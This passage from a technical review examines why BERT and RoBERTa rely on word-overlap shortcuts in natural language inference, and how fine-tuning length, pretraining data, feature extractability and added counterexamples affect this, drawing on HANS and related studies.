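After six epochs, BERT-base answered "entailment" for 59% of the pairs. It got 62.0% of the entailment pairs and 43.5% of the non-entailment pairs right. A model that answered "entailment" at random 59% of the time would do only slightly worse, getting 59% and 41% right, with the same HEUR of about 18. RoBERTa-large after one epoch also had a HEUR of about 18, but its mean accuracy was 91%.

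Mean accuracy has a weakness of its own. A model that answers "entailment" almost every time scores near 50% even if it gives the two kinds of pair quite different probabilities. A standard measure from signal detection theory, d′, corrects for this:

d′ = z(entailment accuracy) − z(100% − non-entailment accuracy)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. The result estimates how far apart the model's scores for the two kinds of pair are, in standard deviations, regardless of the score at which its answer changes. The values below are rough because this method assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width.

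| Model | "Entailment" answers, epoch 1 → 6 | Mean accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 97% → 59% | 50.5 → 52.8 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| BERT-large | 82% → 57% | 59.4 → 75.3 | 0.8 → 1.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 95% → 61% | 54.6 → 87.4 | 1.2 → 2.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 59% → 54% | 90.6 → 96.0 | 3.8 → 4.1 |

By this measure, BERT-base got no better at telling entailment pairs from non-entailment pairs between epochs 1 and 6. It only answered "non-entailment" more often. BERT-large and RoBERTa-base also answered "non-entailment" more often, but they got better at telling the pairs apart too. RoBERTa-base could already tell them apart somewhat after one epoch, although it got fewer than 10% of the non-entailment pairs right.

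Bandel and colleagues don't split the scores by template, so BERT-base may still have improved on some constructions and got worse on others. The smaller BERTs they tested behaved similarly. For BERT-mini and BERT-medium, HEUR fell from 71–91 after one epoch to 28–37 after six, while mean accuracy stayed between 49% and 52%.

The length of fine-tuning also changes how much size and pretraining appear to matter. The table shows the difference in mean accuracy, in points.

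| Comparison | After 1 epoch | After 6 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large instead of BERT-base | +9 | +23 |
| RoBERTa-large instead of RoBERTa-base | +36 | +9 |
| RoBERTa-base instead of BERT-base | +4 | +35 |
| RoBERTa-large instead of BERT-large | +31 | +21 |

After one epoch, RoBERTa's pretraining adds 4 points to BERT-base's score and the larger size adds 9, but both together add 40. After six epochs, they add 35 and 23 separately but only 43 together. The combined gain is therefore larger than the sum of the separate gains early in fine-tuning and smaller than the sum later. This fits the S-shaped curve suggested by the scores of smaller and larger models, if longer fine-tuning also moves a model along that curve. How much of the improvement is attributed to size and how much to pretraining therefore depends on when training stops.

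Outside NLI, Bandel and colleagues found smaller effects. On the non-paraphrases in PAWS, five more epochs raised RoBERTa-base from 9.3% to 21.9% and RoBERTa-large from 19.0% to 23.9%. They also wrote a test of 365 questions that share most of their content words with a passage, and asked models whether the passage answers each question. ELECTRA's results on this test hardly changed between epochs 1 and 6. Bandel and colleagues point out that ELECTRA-large had a somewhat worse HEUR halfway through the first epoch, so some of the change may have come before the end of that epoch.

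### The perplexity test

Bandel and colleagues suspected that pretraining gives larger models their advantage, perhaps by making them better at learning from rare examples of any kind. They tested this on the models before fine-tuning. They took 3,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles too new to be in the models' training data and ranked them by the average probability that three sizes of GPT-2, an older text-generating model, gave them. They used the top 20% as probable sentences and the bottom 20% as improbable ones.

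They then hid each word in turn and recorded the probability that BERT or RoBERTa gave to the hidden word. Perplexity summarizes these probabilities for a sentence of n words:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

| Model | Probable sentences | Improbable sentences |
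|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.5 | 11.2 |
| BERT-large | 2.4 (−4.0%) | 9.5 (−15.1%) |
| RoBERTa-base | 2.4 | 14.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2.2 (−8.3%) | 9.4 (−33.3%) |

Even before fine-tuning, the large models already do slightly better on probable sentences and much better on improbable ones. Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models can memorize more, which helps them with the many rare kinds of sentence in the pretraining text and later with the rare counterexamples in MNLI.

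This evidence is indirect, because predicting a word in an unusual sentence is a different task from learning a rule from a few unusual labelled pairs. The experiment doesn't show that a model with lower perplexity on improbable sentences learns more from each counterexample. Within each family, it also compares models of different sizes with the same amount of pretraining, so it can't show that more pretraining would produce the difference found between large and small models.

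Some of the contrast comes from measuring in perplexity, which can't fall below 1, so a model at 2.5 has little room to improve. Measured by the loss, the logarithm of perplexity, BERT improves from base to large by about 4% on probable sentences and 7% on improbable ones, and RoBERTa by about 10% and 15%. The larger models still gain more on improbable sentences, but the gain is about one and a half times as large as on probable ones, instead of four times.

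Perplexity on improbable sentences is also only weakly related to HANS accuracy in other comparisons. It falls from 75.6 for BERT-tiny to 11.2 for BERT-base, yet all the BERT models in this range have a mean accuracy near 50% on the lexical-overlap pairs. RoBERTa-base has a higher perplexity on improbable sentences than BERT-base but does far better on HANS. However, BERT and RoBERTa split words into different pieces, so their perplexities aren't strictly comparable.

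### The disagreement between the two studies

Bandel and colleagues present their results as a correction to Tu and colleagues, who they say found that size and longer fine-tuning help only marginally. Bandel and colleagues find the effects consistent and "non marginal". But Tu and colleagues say that longer fine-tuning significantly improves results on challenging examples, and report gains of 5 to 10 points on HANS from larger models and more pretraining data. They use "marginal" for PAWS, where Bandel and colleagues also found only modest gains for RoBERTa.

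Much of the remaining difference comes from how each paper measures the effect. Tu and colleagues report overall accuracy on all of HANS. Bandel and colleagues report HEUR on the lexical-overlap third, and compare six epochs with one, although three is more usual. BERT-base's HEUR improved by 75 points, but the matching rise in mean accuracy would add less than one point to an overall HANS score. For RoBERTa-base, the 33-point gain in mean accuracy would add about 11.

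The papers also disagree about BERT-base itself. The comparison below uses mean accuracy on the lexical-overlap set.

| Model | Tu and colleagues, up to 20 epochs | Bandel and colleagues, 6 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 75.8 | 52.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 88.5 | 87.4 |

The results agree closely for RoBERTa-base but differ by 23 points for BERT-base. Tu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 4.9 points between seeds, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. A shift toward one answer cannot explain their higher score either, because a mean of 75.8% requires at least 51.6% on each half. Unlike the other BERT-base, theirs learned to tell many of the pairs apart.

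The extra epochs could be the reason, since BERT-base's HANS accuracy kept rising until about epoch 10 and Bandel and colleagues stopped at six. It could also be the training code. Bandel and colleagues used a standard Hugging Face script, and in *Generalization in NLI* BERT-base scored 15 points lower on HANS with the Hugging Face trainer than with custom code, which needed only four epochs. The 100 runs in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* used Google's code for three epochs and averaged 28% on the lexical-overlap non-entailment pairs, which is between the 3.6% that Bandel and colleagues found after one epoch and the 43.5% they found after six. Running the Hugging Face script for 20 epochs would show whether BERT-base just needs more time to separate the pairs or never does so with those settings.

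## RoBERTa pretrained on one million to thirty billion words

Comparing BERT with RoBERTa can't isolate the effect of the amount of pretraining text. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied that amount by pretraining twelve RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also included the public RoBERTa-base, whose pretraining text they estimate at about 30 billion words.

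They then fine-tuned all 13 models on tasks in which they controlled the share of counterexamples, so the experiment varies two of the four candidate causes, pretraining data and counterexamples. The tasks are much simpler than NLI. In each one, the model gives a single sentence a yes-or-no label, and the training labels fit two rules equally well.

### Twenty tasks with two possible rules

In every task, one rule uses a linguistic feature, which requires some knowledge of grammar to identify, and the other uses a surface feature, which is visible in the string of words or letters.

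| Linguistic features | Surface features |
|---|---|
| The main verb is in the *-ing* form | The sentence contains *the* |
| The sentence has an adjective | The sentence begins with *the* |
| The sentence has an irregular past-tense verb | *The* comes before *a* |
| The sentence has a control construction (*Sue is eager to sleep*, but not *Sue is likely to sleep*) | The sentence exceeds a certain length |
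| | The sentence is in title case |

Pairing each of the four linguistic features with each of the five surface features gives 20 tasks. The next table shows sentences from the task that pairs the *-ing* rule with the presence of *the*.

| Use | Sentence | Main verb in *-ing* | Contains *the* | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase | Yes | Yes | 1 |
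| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase | No | No | 0 |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children | Yes | No | 1 |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children | No | Yes | 0 |

Every sentence here has a verb in *-ing*, so a model has to find the main verb to apply the linguistic rule. In the training sentences, looking for *the* also gives the right label. The two rules give different labels on the test sentences, which come from different templates than the training sentences, so recognizing a familiar sentence pattern doesn't help.

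Warstadt and colleagues score each model with the Matthews correlation between its answers and the linguistic labels on the test sentences. They call this the linguistic bias score (LBS):

LBS = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN count the correct 1s and 0s, and FP and FN count the incorrect 1s and 0s. If the two labels are equally common and the model is equally accurate on both, the score is 2 × accuracy − 1. A model that always follows the linguistic rule scores 1, one that always follows the surface rule scores −1, and one that gets 75% of the sentences right scores 0.5. A score near 0 is harder to interpret because the model may mix the two rules or follow neither.

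In the inoculation runs, counterexamples replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%). One type of counterexample was a sentence labelled 1 that had an *-ing* main verb but no *the*. Each run lasted five epochs. Longer fine-tuning was no more effective in pilot runs, although it did help on HANS.

### Representing a feature and preferring it

A model can prefer a feature only if it can detect that feature. Warstadt and colleagues therefore ran nine control tasks, one per feature, in which that feature alone determined the label. Most models scored close to the maximum, even on sentences from new templates, but those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on the adjective and control-construction tasks.

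A model pretrained on only a million words could learn from unambiguous labels to detect whether the main verb ends in *-ing*. But when a surface rule fitted the training labels equally well, all the models pretrained on up to a billion words clearly preferred the surface rule overall. Only RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about thirty billion words, chose the linguistic rule with some regularity, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent linguistic features early in pretraining but need far more text before they prefer to use them.

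This would fit BERT-base's early failures on HANS. The model had enough pretraining to represent the grammar, but perhaps too little to rely on it rather than on word overlap.

The models learned the features early partly because Warstadt and colleagues had dropped several candidates that the models failed to detect in initial experiments. One of these was whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms, and only RoBERTa-base could solve that control task. Some linguistic features therefore take a lot of text to learn, and NLI may require some of them.

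The preference also depended on the surface feature. Even without counterexamples, most models did not rely on sentence length, but they relied strongly on title case. Only RoBERTa-base usually preferred the linguistic rule to the presence of *the* without counterexamples, when *the* predicted the training labels perfectly.

### How pretraining changes the number of counterexamples needed

Warstadt and colleagues plot the scores as distributions over all tasks and runs and describe how much inoculation moves each group of models from the surface rule to the linguistic one. The table gives their percentages as numbers of counterexamples.

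| Pretraining text | Preference without counterexamples | Counterexamples at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | Surface | Switch incomplete at 100 |
| 10 million | Surface | Between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million | Surface | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Surface | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | Mixed, with some linguistic preference | Switch already under way at 0 |

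More pretraining lowers the number of counterexamples a model needs, but the size of the reduction is uncertain because Warstadt and colleagues tested only three inoculation rates. Increasing pretraining from 100 million to 1 billion words could have cut the number needed tenfold, from just under 100 to just over 10, or hardly at all, from just over 30 to just under 30. The models pretrained on 10 million and 100 million words both needed between about 30 and 100 counterexamples, so the numbers they needed could differ by a factor of three.

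On the task that pairs irregular verbs with title case, the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words learned the verb rule reliably only with 100 counterexamples, while RoBERTa-base needed 10. The models pretrained on 1 million words eventually stopped following title case but never learned the verb rule. A model trained on counterexamples can therefore abandon a shortcut without learning the right rule, much as BERT-base began to answer "non-entailment" more often on HANS without getting better at distinguishing entailment from non-entailment.

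A hundred counterexamples are enough to change the behaviour of a model pretrained on 10 million words but not of one pretrained on 1 million, so their effect depends on the amount of pretraining. The effect of pretraining also depends on counterexamples, since without them models still preferred surface rules overall when the pretraining text increased from 1 million to 1 billion words.

The exact inoculation rates don't carry over to MNLI, because the surface rule in the single-sentence tasks applies to every training sentence, while the overlap shortcut applies only to pairs with complete overlap. By McCoy and colleagues' count, counterexamples make up 11% of those pairs in MNLI's training data but only 0.07% of all its training pairs, slightly below the lowest inoculation rate.

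RoBERTa-base sometimes chose the linguistic rule in Warstadt and colleagues' tasks without any counterexamples, but its HANS accuracy fell to about 50% when Tu and colleagues removed the high-overlap non-entailment pairs from MNLI. Warstadt and colleagues note that the correct rule in NLI combines syntax, meaning and knowledge of the world, and they expect models to need more pretraining to prefer such a rule than to prefer the linguistic features in their tasks. If so, a model could have enough pretraining to prefer the *-ing* rule but still need counterexamples to avoid relying on word overlap.

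### What differed besides the amount of text

For each amount of text, Warstadt and colleagues tried various settings and kept three models of the same size with the lowest perplexity on validation text. The third column below shows the maximum number of training sequences, calculated by multiplying the step limit by the number of sequences per step. Some runs may have stopped earlier.

| Pretraining text | Parameters | Sequences processed, at most | Validation perplexity |
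|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 45 million | 5–51 million | 134–153 |
| 10 million | 125 million | 5–16 million | 10.8–11.6 |
| 100 million | 125 million | 16–51 million | 4.6–5.0 |
| 1 billion | 125 million | 32–127 million | 3.8–4.3 |
| About 30 billion | 125 million | About 4 billion | – |

The models pretrained on 1 million words have 6 layers instead of 12, so their failure to switch could be partly due to their smaller size. The other models are all as large as RoBERTa-base.

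A more serious problem is that RoBERTa-base, at the top of the range, comes from a different research group and a single pretraining run. It processed at least 30 times as many sequences as the other models, and its pretraining text is more varied. The regular preference for linguistic rules appears only in this model, so it could come from the amount of text, its variety or the length of training. Warstadt and colleagues tested no models between the last two rows, where BERT's 3.3 billion words fall, so their results can't show how much of the preference develops between BERT's amount of text and RoBERTa's.

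Their models could still help show whether new text matters more than extra passes over the same text. One model pretrained on 100 million words and one pretrained on 1 billion were both limited to 100,000 steps of 512 sequences each. A second pair shared a limit of 31,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each. The models in each pair were the same size and had the same maximum amount of training, but one had ten times as much text. Warstadt and colleagues pool the three models at each amount of text, so they don't report this comparison.

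The pooled results for models pretrained on small and large amounts of text cover somewhat different tasks, because Warstadt and colleagues excluded a model's results on any task where it scored below a Matthews correlation of 0.7 on the control. For models pretrained on 1 million or 10 million words, this removes many results for the adjective and control-construction features, which account for half of the 20 tasks.

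### Predicting which feature a model will use

The control tasks record whether a model can learn a feature by the end of fine-tuning, but two models can both pass while one finds the feature much harder. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured this difficulty. They proposed that a model's choice between a target feature, which always gives the right label, and a spurious feature, which usually does, depends on two things:

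- how easily the model can extract each feature after pretraining
- how often the spurious feature occurs without the target in the fine-tuning data, which is the counterexample rate.

They measure extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to send a feature's labels to someone who already has the sentences. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. Before each new block, both sides train the same classifier on the labels sent so far, and its predictions make the next labels cheaper to send:

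MDL = −Σ log₂ p(correct label)

Here p is the probability from the classifier trained on the earlier blocks. A label with p = 0.5 costs 1 bit, while one with p = 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits. A feature that the model learns from a few examples therefore has a low MDL. The relative extractability of the target is

MDL(spurious) / MDL(target)

and it is above 1 when the target is the easier feature to extract.

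Lovering and colleagues first tested the idea on a small network that classified sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the target feature was whether it contained a 1, the ratio was about 1.26, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training data were counterexamples. When the target feature was whether the first and last numbers were equal, the ratio was 0.001, and the network failed even with a large share of counterexamples.

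They then fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one task, the target feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. *The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman* has both features. Changing the verb to *wounds* makes the sentence a counterexample, because it is now ungrammatical but *lawyer* is still singular. There were 20 such tasks, each with 2,000 initial training sentences and counterexample rates from 0% to 50%.

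The table gives rank correlations across these tasks between extractability and the F-score, a measure of accuracy, averaged over all counterexample rates. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pretrained Models* includes correlations for each feature's MDL alone and for the ratio.

| Model | Ratio | Target MDL alone | Spurious MDL alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | −0.72 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | −0.26 | 0.80 |
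| GPT-2 | 0.73 | −0.56 | 0.55 |
| T5 | 0.57 | −0.91 | 0.04 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

The ratio predicts performance well for the pretrained language models, although for T5 the difficulty of the target feature alone is a much better predictor. The LSTM, which had pretrained word vectors but no pretraining on whole sentences, could learn the target in only 11 of the 20 tasks, and for most of those it needed a counterexample rate of 50%. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, the pretrained models used it even without counterexamples.

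This account offers another interpretation of Warstadt and colleagues' main finding. They describe pretraining as first teaching a model the features and later teaching it which ones matter. But a model that already passes a control task may still become quicker at finding the feature it tests as pretraining continues. If so, the model could start to prefer linguistic rules once grammar becomes about as easy to extract as the surface features, without a separate stage of learning which features matter.

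Lovering and colleagues don't test this. Their correlations compare tasks within one model, not models with different amounts of pretraining, and they note that they haven't shown a causal relationship. Measuring the MDL ratios in Warstadt and colleagues' twelve models would show whether the ratio rises with the amount of pretraining text and whether the preference changes with the ratio. MDL is close to the behaviour it predicts because it is measured by fine-tuning all the model's weights, and it shows how quickly fine-tuning picks up a feature when no other feature competes with it.

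The pattern extends to fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively when the prompt had the target feature and negatively when it didn't. For three targets of increasing difficulty, the model needed counterexample rates of 1%, 5% and 50% to earn a high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature. In the hardest task, it may have done this by writing negative text for every prompt, since its reward fell sharply on prompts with both features. On prompts with only the target feature, more counterexamples helped in some tasks but not in others.

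Pretraining can also reverse which of two features an image model learns more easily. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) compares two versions of the same network on photographs of dogs and cats in which the animal's colour usually matched the label. Without pretraining, colour was more available than the true label, and the network relied on it. Pretraining on ImageNet made the true label more available throughout training, and the network relied more on that. ImageNet contains dogs and cats, so this pretraining had already taught the network almost exactly the distinction the task required.

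### Why predicting hidden words might weaken a shortcut

Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, gives a theoretical reason why BERT's kind of pretraining could help. Suppose a particular word in a sentence is a shortcut, X₁, which predicts the label Y well but imperfectly. The rest of the sentence, X₂, determines the label completely but is harder to learn from. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the hidden word from its context, so it learns the probabilities

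Π = P(X₁ | X₂)

If these predictions are perfect, Π carries at least as much information about the label as the shortcut word does:

I(Π; Y) ≥ I(X₁; Y)

Π contains all the information the context has about the hidden word X₁, so once Π is known, the rest of the context provides no more information about X₁. Because the label depends only on the context, X₁ then provides no more information about the label either. Any information X₁ has about the label must therefore already be in Π.

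Suppose a word appears in 90% of hateful posts and 10% of other posts, and the context always reveals which kind a post is. Labeling posts as hateful only if they contain the word is right 90% of the time. But a model that predicts the hidden word as well as the context allows will give it a probability of 0.9 in hateful posts and 0.1 in others, so that probability identifies the label every time.

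An informative feature can still be hard to learn, but Chiang also proves that some learning method can use Π at least as quickly as the shortcut word, with error shrinking in proportion to 1/n for n examples in both cases. The proof doesn't guarantee that a neural network will learn this way, so he tested small networks on artificial data. With 500 possible contexts and a shortcut that was 96% accurate, pretraining reduced the average number of steps a two-layer network needed to reach perfect accuracy from 1,953 to 857. When the shortcut was useless, pretraining made almost no difference (392 steps without it, 407 with it).

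Chiang then pretrained BERT-sized models on the training text of two real tasks and varied which words could be masked during pretraining. In hate-speech detection, the shortcut words were mentions of minority groups, and he measured the share of harmless posts mentioning these groups that the models flagged as hateful. In recognizing names of people, places and organizations, the shortcut was the names themselves, so he tested the models on new names.

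| Pretraining | Harmless posts flagged | F-score on new names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 38.7 |
| Shortcut words never hidden | 32.5% | 53.2 |
| Same number of random words never hidden | 25.7% | 56.5 |

In the last two rows, the same number of words is hidden on average, so the difference between them comes from hiding the shortcut words. This accounts for about a third of the reduction in false alarms from pretraining (6.8 of 20.6 points) and about a fifth of the gain on new names, so most of the benefit of pretraining in these tests must come from something else.

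The theory applies only loosely to HANS. Word overlap is a relation between two sentences, and hiding one word doesn't remove it. BERT and RoBERTa both learn to predict hidden words, so the theory could explain a difference between them only if RoBERTa's predictions are closer to perfect. The theory better fits Warstadt and colleagues' finding that RoBERTa-base usually avoided the shortcut based on the single word *the* but still had trouble avoiding the one based on title case, which affects every word in the sentence. Chiang also acknowledges that, in practice, fine-tuned models receive sentences with no words hidden, and that a model's predictions for other words may themselves depend on the shortcut word.

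### Later tests with up to 100 million words

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to pretrain models on small amounts of text (10 million or 100 million words), adopted some of Warstadt and colleagues' tasks. *Not all layers are equally as important* (2023) describes this reduced set, which has five control tasks and six ambiguous ones.

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports largely negative scores on the ambiguous tasks, like those of Warstadt and colleagues' small models. Comparable models usually scored higher with the larger corpus, but not always. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023) reports that one entry, BootBERT, scored −9.7 with 10 million words and 27.7 with 100 million, on a scale where 100 is a perfect linguistic preference. Another entry, ELC-BERT, which changes how the layers of a BERT-like model connect, had high positive scores on average, sometimes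 well above those of Llama 2, a much larger model with far more pretraining. Some models can therefore learn to prefer linguistic rules without billions of words of pretraining.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) compares several of these models on a different measure, how often they prefer a rule based on the hierarchical structure of a sentence. It includes Warstadt and colleagues' smaller models under the name MiniBERTa.

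| Model | 1 million words | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniBERTa | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| ELC-BERT | – | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| GPT-BERT | – | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 | – | 0.66 | 0.75 |

All four kinds of model improve with more text. The gain from 10 million to 100 million words ranges from 0.05 to 0.15, about the same as the spread between models trained on the same amount of text. ELC-BERT with 10 million words matches MiniBERTa with 100 million, although the two also learned from different kinds of text.

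## Adding counterexamples or giving them more weight

When counterexamples were deleted from MNLI, most models' accuracy on HANS fell back to about 50%. The opposite experiment uses the same pretrained model but adds new counterexamples or gives more weight to those already in MNLI. If BERT then gets the HANS pairs right, its pretraining must have given it enough grammar for them, and ordinary MNLI training didn't make use of it. If BERT still fails, it probably needs different pretraining or many more examples.

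### Training on the HANS templates

McCoy and colleagues used the 30 HANS templates to generate 30,000 pairs that are not in HANS, added them to MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, and retrained all four of their models. The table gives accuracy on the non-entailment pairs before and after retraining.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 1% → 26% | 2% → 74% | 3% → 100% |
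| ESIM | 1% → 100% | 2% → 100% | 1% → 100% |
| SPINN | 2% → 90% | 6% → 100% | 11% → 100% |
| BERT-base | 16% → 100% | 4% → 100% | 16% → 100% |

DA has no information about word order, so no number of examples could train it to recognize a subject-object swap. The extra pairs did not lower MNLI accuracy for BERT (84.1% before, 84.4% after) or ESIM, but they lowered it by three points for SPINN and six for DA.

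A model trained on the new pairs could score 100% by learning which of the 30 templates go with which label, without learning anything about entailment. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran five more experiments. In each one, they left six templates out of the added data and tested the model on those six, so that every template was held out once. They publish the results for each template, and averaging them gives the middle column below.

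| | MNLI only | Template withheld | All templates added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, non-entailment | 12% | 56% | 100% |
| BERT-base, entailment | 97% | 73% | 100% |
| BERT-base, mean | 55% | 64% | 100% |
| ESIM, non-entailment | 1% | 35% | 100% |
| ESIM, entailment | 99% | 71% | 100% |
| ESIM, mean | 50% | 53% | 100% |

The objection is mostly right about ESIM, which scored perfectly on templates it had trained on and close to chance on the others. BERT did better, but only about a fifth of its gain in mean accuracy carried over to constructions it hadn't trained on. ESIM had no pretraining on whole sentences, so pretraining may explain the difference, although the two models' architectures also differ.

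BERT's average combines very different outcomes. In several cases, McCoy and colleagues withheld both the entailment and the non-entailment version of a construction, which shows whether BERT could tell them apart.

| Withheld construction | Non-entailment | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases, lexical overlap | 97% | 100% |
| Relative clauses, lexical overlap | 84% | 100% |
| Adverbs (*probably*, *certainly*) | 84% | 96% |
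| Two clauses joined by *or* or *and* | 44% | 100% |
| Clause under a verb (*said*, *remembered*) | 98% | 43% |
| Clause under *unless* or *because* | 100% | 3% |
| Clause outside one under *unless* or *although* | 17% | 97% |

In the first three rows, BERT clearly learned something general. The adverb result is the most convincing, because BERT had to distinguish *certainly*, which preserves the truth of a sentence, from *probably*, which doesn't. With *unless* and *because*, BERT labeled almost every example "non-entailment". It scored only 3% on the entailment examples, so its 100% on the non-entailment examples isn't evidence of learning.

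BERT did worst on the passives. When McCoy and colleagues withheld the entailed passives from the training data but kept the non-entailed ones, BERT got 0% of the entailed passives right. In the reverse experiment, it got 0% of the non-entailed passives right. McCoy and colleagues think BERT may have learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise always goes with one label. They report no repeated runs for any of these experiments, so the result for any single template could be partly chance.

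McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on an older set of overlap pairs by Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues. Its sentences are comparisons. In one pair, the premise says that the cat is not nastier than the dog, and the hypothesis swaps the two animals. HANS has no comparisons and uses different vocabulary. Training on HANS-like examples raised accuracy on the non-entailment pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Accuracy on the entailment pairs stayed at 100%, so BERT had not simply become more likely to answer "non-entailment" regardless of the pair. McCoy and colleagues suggest that accuracy on the long sentences rose little because most HANS sentences are short.

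### Swapping subjects and objects in MNLI sentences

A cleaner way to avoid teaching the test is to add one construction and look for improvement on the others. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* describes such an experiment, which uses sentences from MNLI instead of the HANS templates. The researchers wanted to choose between two explanations of BERT's failure:

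- Under the missed connection hypothesis, BERT has the relevant syntax from pretraining, but MNLI has too few examples to show that the task requires it. A small number of examples of one construction should then help with many constructions.
- Under the representational inadequacy hypothesis, pretraining never gave BERT the syntax. Each construction should then need its own examples, and a lot of them.

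The researchers searched MNLI for sentences whose subject and object are both full noun phrases, and transformed them in two ways. Inversion swaps the subject and object, so *This small collection contains 16 El Grecos* becomes *16 El Grecos contain this small collection*. Passivization makes the sentence passive, which keeps its meaning unless the researchers also swap the nouns. They paired each transformed sentence with either the original MNLI premise or its untransformed version.

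Nobody checked the generated examples by hand. Inversion produced sentences such as *A lot of noise made the carriage*, and some labels were wrong. For example, "The buyer met the seller" does entail "The seller met the buyer". The researchers made sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 pairs, added each to MNLI, and fine-tuned BERT-base with 5 seeds per set, or 15 for the most successful method. Their baseline was the 100 ordinary BERT runs, which averaged 28% on the lexical-overlap non-entailment pairs. The table gives accuracy on the same pairs.

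| Added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, paired with the same sentence | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| Inversion, paired with the MNLI premise | 7% | 40% | 44% |
| Passivization, paired with the same sentence | 41% | 43% | 31% |
| Passivization, paired with the MNLI premise | 23% | 35% | 54% |
| Inversion and passivization, paired with the same sentence | 32% | 64% | 71% |
| Words in random order, random labels | 26% | 19% | 35% |

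MNLI accuracy stayed at about 84%. The best method needed only 405 pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, and tripling that number brought almost no further improvement.

The change is larger than that 0.1% suggests. By McCoy and colleagues' count, MNLI has 2,419 pairs with complete overlap, of which 261 (11%) are counterexamples. Pairing a sentence with its own inversion nearly always produces another complete-overlap counterexample. Adding 101 of them raises the share of counterexamples to 14%, adding 405 raises it to 24%, and adding 1,215 raises it to 41%, which leaves the shortcut right for only 59% of complete-overlap pairs. This may also be why inversion worked less well with the original MNLI premise, which usually has different words from the hypothesis and so barely changes the shortcut's accuracy on complete-overlap pairs.

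### Does BERT have the syntax?

The next table shows accuracy on non-entailment pairs, by construction, for BERT with 1,215 inverted pairs. The last column gives the average accuracy for the 30 RoBERTa-base runs described earlier, which used MNLI alone.

| Construction | BERT-base | BERT-base with inversion | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 19% | 100% | 91% |
| Prepositional phrase | 41% | 89% | 83% |
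| Relative clause | 33% | 83% | 77% |
| Conjunction | 45% | 81% | 67% |
| Passive | 1% | 13% | 18% |
| Subsequence: relative clause on subject | 7% | 13% | 46% |
| Constituent: clause under *if* or *unless* | 41% | 49% | 60% |
| Constituent: adverb such as *probably* | 6% | 13% | 17% |

The second to fourth rows are the main evidence for the missed connection hypothesis. None of the added pairs was built to teach relative clauses, but accuracy on them rose from 33% to 83%, so BERT must already have represented much of their structure. The last four rows favour representational inadequacy, or at least show where a small number of added pairs isn't enough. Adding 1,215 passivized pairs didn't help with the HANS passives either (1%), even though they used the same construction.

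On the first four constructions, a thousand extra pairs raised BERT's accuracy slightly above RoBERTa's. BERT's pretraining was therefore sufficient for those constructions, and it mainly lacked enough fine-tuning examples that required what it had learned in pretraining. For RoBERTa, the counterexamples already in MNLI seem to have been enough. This explanation doesn't extend to RoBERTa's large lead on relative clauses attached to the subject, because inversion barely changed BERT's accuracy there.

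The rise in BERT's accuracy on the lexical-overlap non-entailment pairs, from 28% to 73%, overstates its overall improvement, because its accuracy on the lexical-overlap entailment pairs fell from 96% to 77%. The mean of the two rose from 62% to 75%. Accuracy on the whole of HANS rose only from 57% to 62%, because BERT hardly improved on the subsequence and constituent pairs. When Bandel and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base for six epochs, it reached 77% on the lexical-overlap non-entailment pairs while keeping 98% on the entailment ones.

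The researchers conclude that inversion made BERT sensitive to abstract syntax. Their results also fit a simpler rule of answering "non-entailment" when a noun that comes after the verb in the premise comes before it in the hypothesis. In the examples they give, this happens in the four lexical-overlap constructions that improved most. For instance, the premise *The actors called the banker who the tourists saw* is paired with the hypothesis *The banker called the tourists*, so *banker* moves from after *called* to before it. This doesn't happen in the non-entailed passives, which barely improved (premise *The senators were helped by the managers*, hypothesis *The senators helped the managers*).

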